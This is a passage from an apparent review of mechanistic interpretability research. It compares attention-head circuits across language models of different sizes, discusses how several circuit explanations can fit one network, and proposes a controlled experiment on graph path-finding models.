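| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 63% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 48% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42 | 61% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, the strongest heads sit at similar relative depths. In plots of the first two principal components, "Yes" and "No" prompts separate only after these heads' layers. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the heads create a "greater than" signal. In the Llama and Gemma models, the prompts separate before the strongest head's layer. The researchers conclude that these models spread the computation over many components and that the Qwen circuit is not universal.

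The patching results only partly support this contrast. Llama's strongest head has about 2.6 times the effect of its second-strongest, a larger gap than in any of the Qwen models. Gemma fits the description of a distributed computation better, yet its strongest head is at almost the same relative depth as the strongest heads in Qwen. The Qwen models could also have an earlier signal that doesn't appear in the plots because it lies outside the first two components.

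The connections between heads also varied within the Qwen family. One path from layer 15 to a key head in layer 17 had an effect of 0.25 in Qwen3-1.7B, and a comparable path had an effect of 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B. The largest effect reported for any path was 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The evidence for these connections is therefore good only in the two smallest models, although Bhardia and colleagues call the structure consistent across all four.

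Both non-Qwen models are larger than every Qwen model, which makes it hard to fully separate the effects of family and size. But the step from 7 to 8 billion parameters is small, so differences in architecture or training are a more likely explanation than size.

### Training data as a common cause

Components could recur across sizes because the training data have a similar structure. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, develop this idea for text in which one hidden variable influences the whole sequence and others influence its parts:

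$$p(X,Z^{(0)},Z^{(1)}) = p(Z^{(0)})\,p(Z^{(1)}\mid Z^{(0)})\prod_t p(x_t\mid Z^{(1)}_t,Z^{(0)}).$$

For example, $Z^{(0)}$ could be the topic of a document, $Z^{(1)}$ the subject of each paragraph and $x_t$ the words. To predict the words well, a model has to combine clues about the topic from separate paragraphs. Rohweder and colleagues argue that this leads to induction heads, function vectors (activations that summarize a task from examples in the prompt) and the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate when one is removed.

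Induction heads, function vectors and compensation for removed heads were all much stronger in small transformers trained on synthetic sequences with the top-level variable than in identical transformers trained on sequences without it. In larger models, induction heads and compensation for removed layers appeared after training on a hierarchical grammar, and also in OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text. A model trained on sequences without hierarchy developed neither.

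These experiments give stronger evidence for an effect of data than for constancy across model sizes. They don't include a series of models that differ only in size, and the researchers didn't measure function vectors in OLMo-1B. In the larger models, the researchers measured compensation only for whole layers. In the small models, whole-layer compensation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

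The Hydra effect could make the same algorithm look different in models of different sizes. If larger models have more backup heads, patching a single head will change their output less. Rohweder and colleagues expect redundancy to increase with size, but they don't test this.

### When only the method carries over

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether circuit methods still work in a large model. They studied how the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla picks the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Using activation patching and related methods, they identified a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that directly affect the answer. Some heads seemed to identify an option by its place in the list, but this only partly explained their behaviour when the options had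 random labels instead of A, B, C and D.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) applies the same method to twelve models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The method splits the logit of the predicted token into positive and negative contributions from single feed-forward units and attention channels, then searches for a small set of these components that still produces the same token when every other component at that position is set to zero. The sets contained 2 to 16 components, and the largest models were among those with the smallest sets.

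Similar counts don't imply the same algorithm, because two sets of eight components can do different things. The test also removes components at only one position. In path merging, much of the search happens at other positions, so the remaining components might just copy a finished answer. The method assumes that attention runs before the feed-forward block in each layer. Oskin therefore leaves out the Pythia models, which run the two in parallel, so the results can't be compared with those of Tigges and colleagues.

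### Several explanations for one network

Even within one network, several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows this for XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms use different intermediate values but always give the same output.

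A test of every possible sub-network in a trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the intermediate values. They tested these places with interchange interventions, which replace an intermediate value in both the algorithm and the network with its value from another input. A match is perfect if the algorithm and the network always give the same output after the replacement. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

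Widening the network's hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. If this also holds for transformers, researchers are more likely to find a small model's algorithm somewhere in a larger model as the larger model's size increases, whether or not that model relies on it.

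*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reaches an even stronger conclusion about methods that learn where a network stores intermediate values. These methods train an invertible function, called an alignment map, to translate the network's activations into an algorithm's variables. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof also requires, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

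Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task with John and Mary. With a complex map, the algorithm predicted the result of every test intervention on models with random weights, which can't solve the task. A perfect score at every size would therefore not show that the models share an algorithm, or even that they have learned one.

### How researchers respond to the problem

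One remedy is to use simpler maps, such as linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after full training, around when the model became good at the task, so a linear map can distinguish this trained model from a random one. But using only linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, and some evidence suggests they don't always.

Researchers can also test whether a map generalizes. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, because it depends on complete knowledge of the network and its activations. Their trained maps worked on new prompts of the same kind, so a useful test needs prompts of a different kind. Kumon and Yanaka ran this test with new vocabulary and sentence templates. Activation patching gave consistent results, but a learned linear direction often failed, so even a simple map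 can overfit.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic view, in which several explanations are acceptable as long as they predict and control the model's behaviour. This may be enough for correcting a model's errors, but it isn't enough for deciding whether models of two sizes share an algorithm, because two equally useful explanations could lead to opposite conclusions.

To find a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several criteria and using stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. They leave open the possibility that some networks have no unique explanation.

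Brinkmann, Saparov and their colleagues didn't train alignment maps, so the result about complex maps doesn't apply directly to their work. But several explanations can still pass their tests, since a step of backward chaining can also count as a small path merge.

### A fair comparison on graphs

The latent planning results come from models that differ in data, training and architecture as well as size. A fair experiment would train a new series of models and control these factors:

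| Factor | What to hold fixed or match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | The same graphs in the same order, with lookaheads from 1 to 20 equally common | The choice of graphs can decide whether a model learns to search |
| Input and training objective | Edge format, attention mask, position encoding and loss | Each of these can change the circuit |
| Architecture | Depth while width varies, then width while depth varies | Parameter count mixes the two |
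| Accuracy | Similar accuracy at each lookahead, with a second comparison after equal training | A failing model may not have a search circuit |
| Analysis | The same interventions, thresholds and candidate algorithms | A looser test can make circuits look more alike |

Each size would also need several random seeds. Oskin's eight baseline models differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data, yet three failed to converge. Comparing models of the same size would show how much circuits vary from seed to seed.

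The series could include models with 8 and 32 layers. At a lookahead of 20, an 8-layer model has too few layers for backward chaining, which adds one edge per layer, but a 32-layer model could use either backward chaining or path merging. The comparison would show whether deeper models switch to backward chaining, the slower method, when they have enough layers for it.

Researchers could test which algorithm each model uses by swapping in activations from a second version of the two-branch graph. In this version, A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3, so the path from A1 reaches B4. Researchers would replace the activations at both positions of A1 after a middle layer with those from the second version. If the model merges paths, A1's set now contains B4 instead of A4, and the model should lose its preference for A1. If the model steps back from the goal at the final position, its answer should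 stay the same, because A1's edges are identical in both versions.

The test is easiest to interpret in models without a causal mask, where A1's position can attend to the whole edge list. It needs no trained map. Patching both positions together reduces the risk that one compensates for the other. A model that stores distances to other nodes at A1 would react the same way as one that merges paths, so telling them apart would take a further intervention on distance alone. Models with random weights and models that judge connectivity by node degree should go through the same analysis, to check that it doesn't find a search algorithm where there is none.
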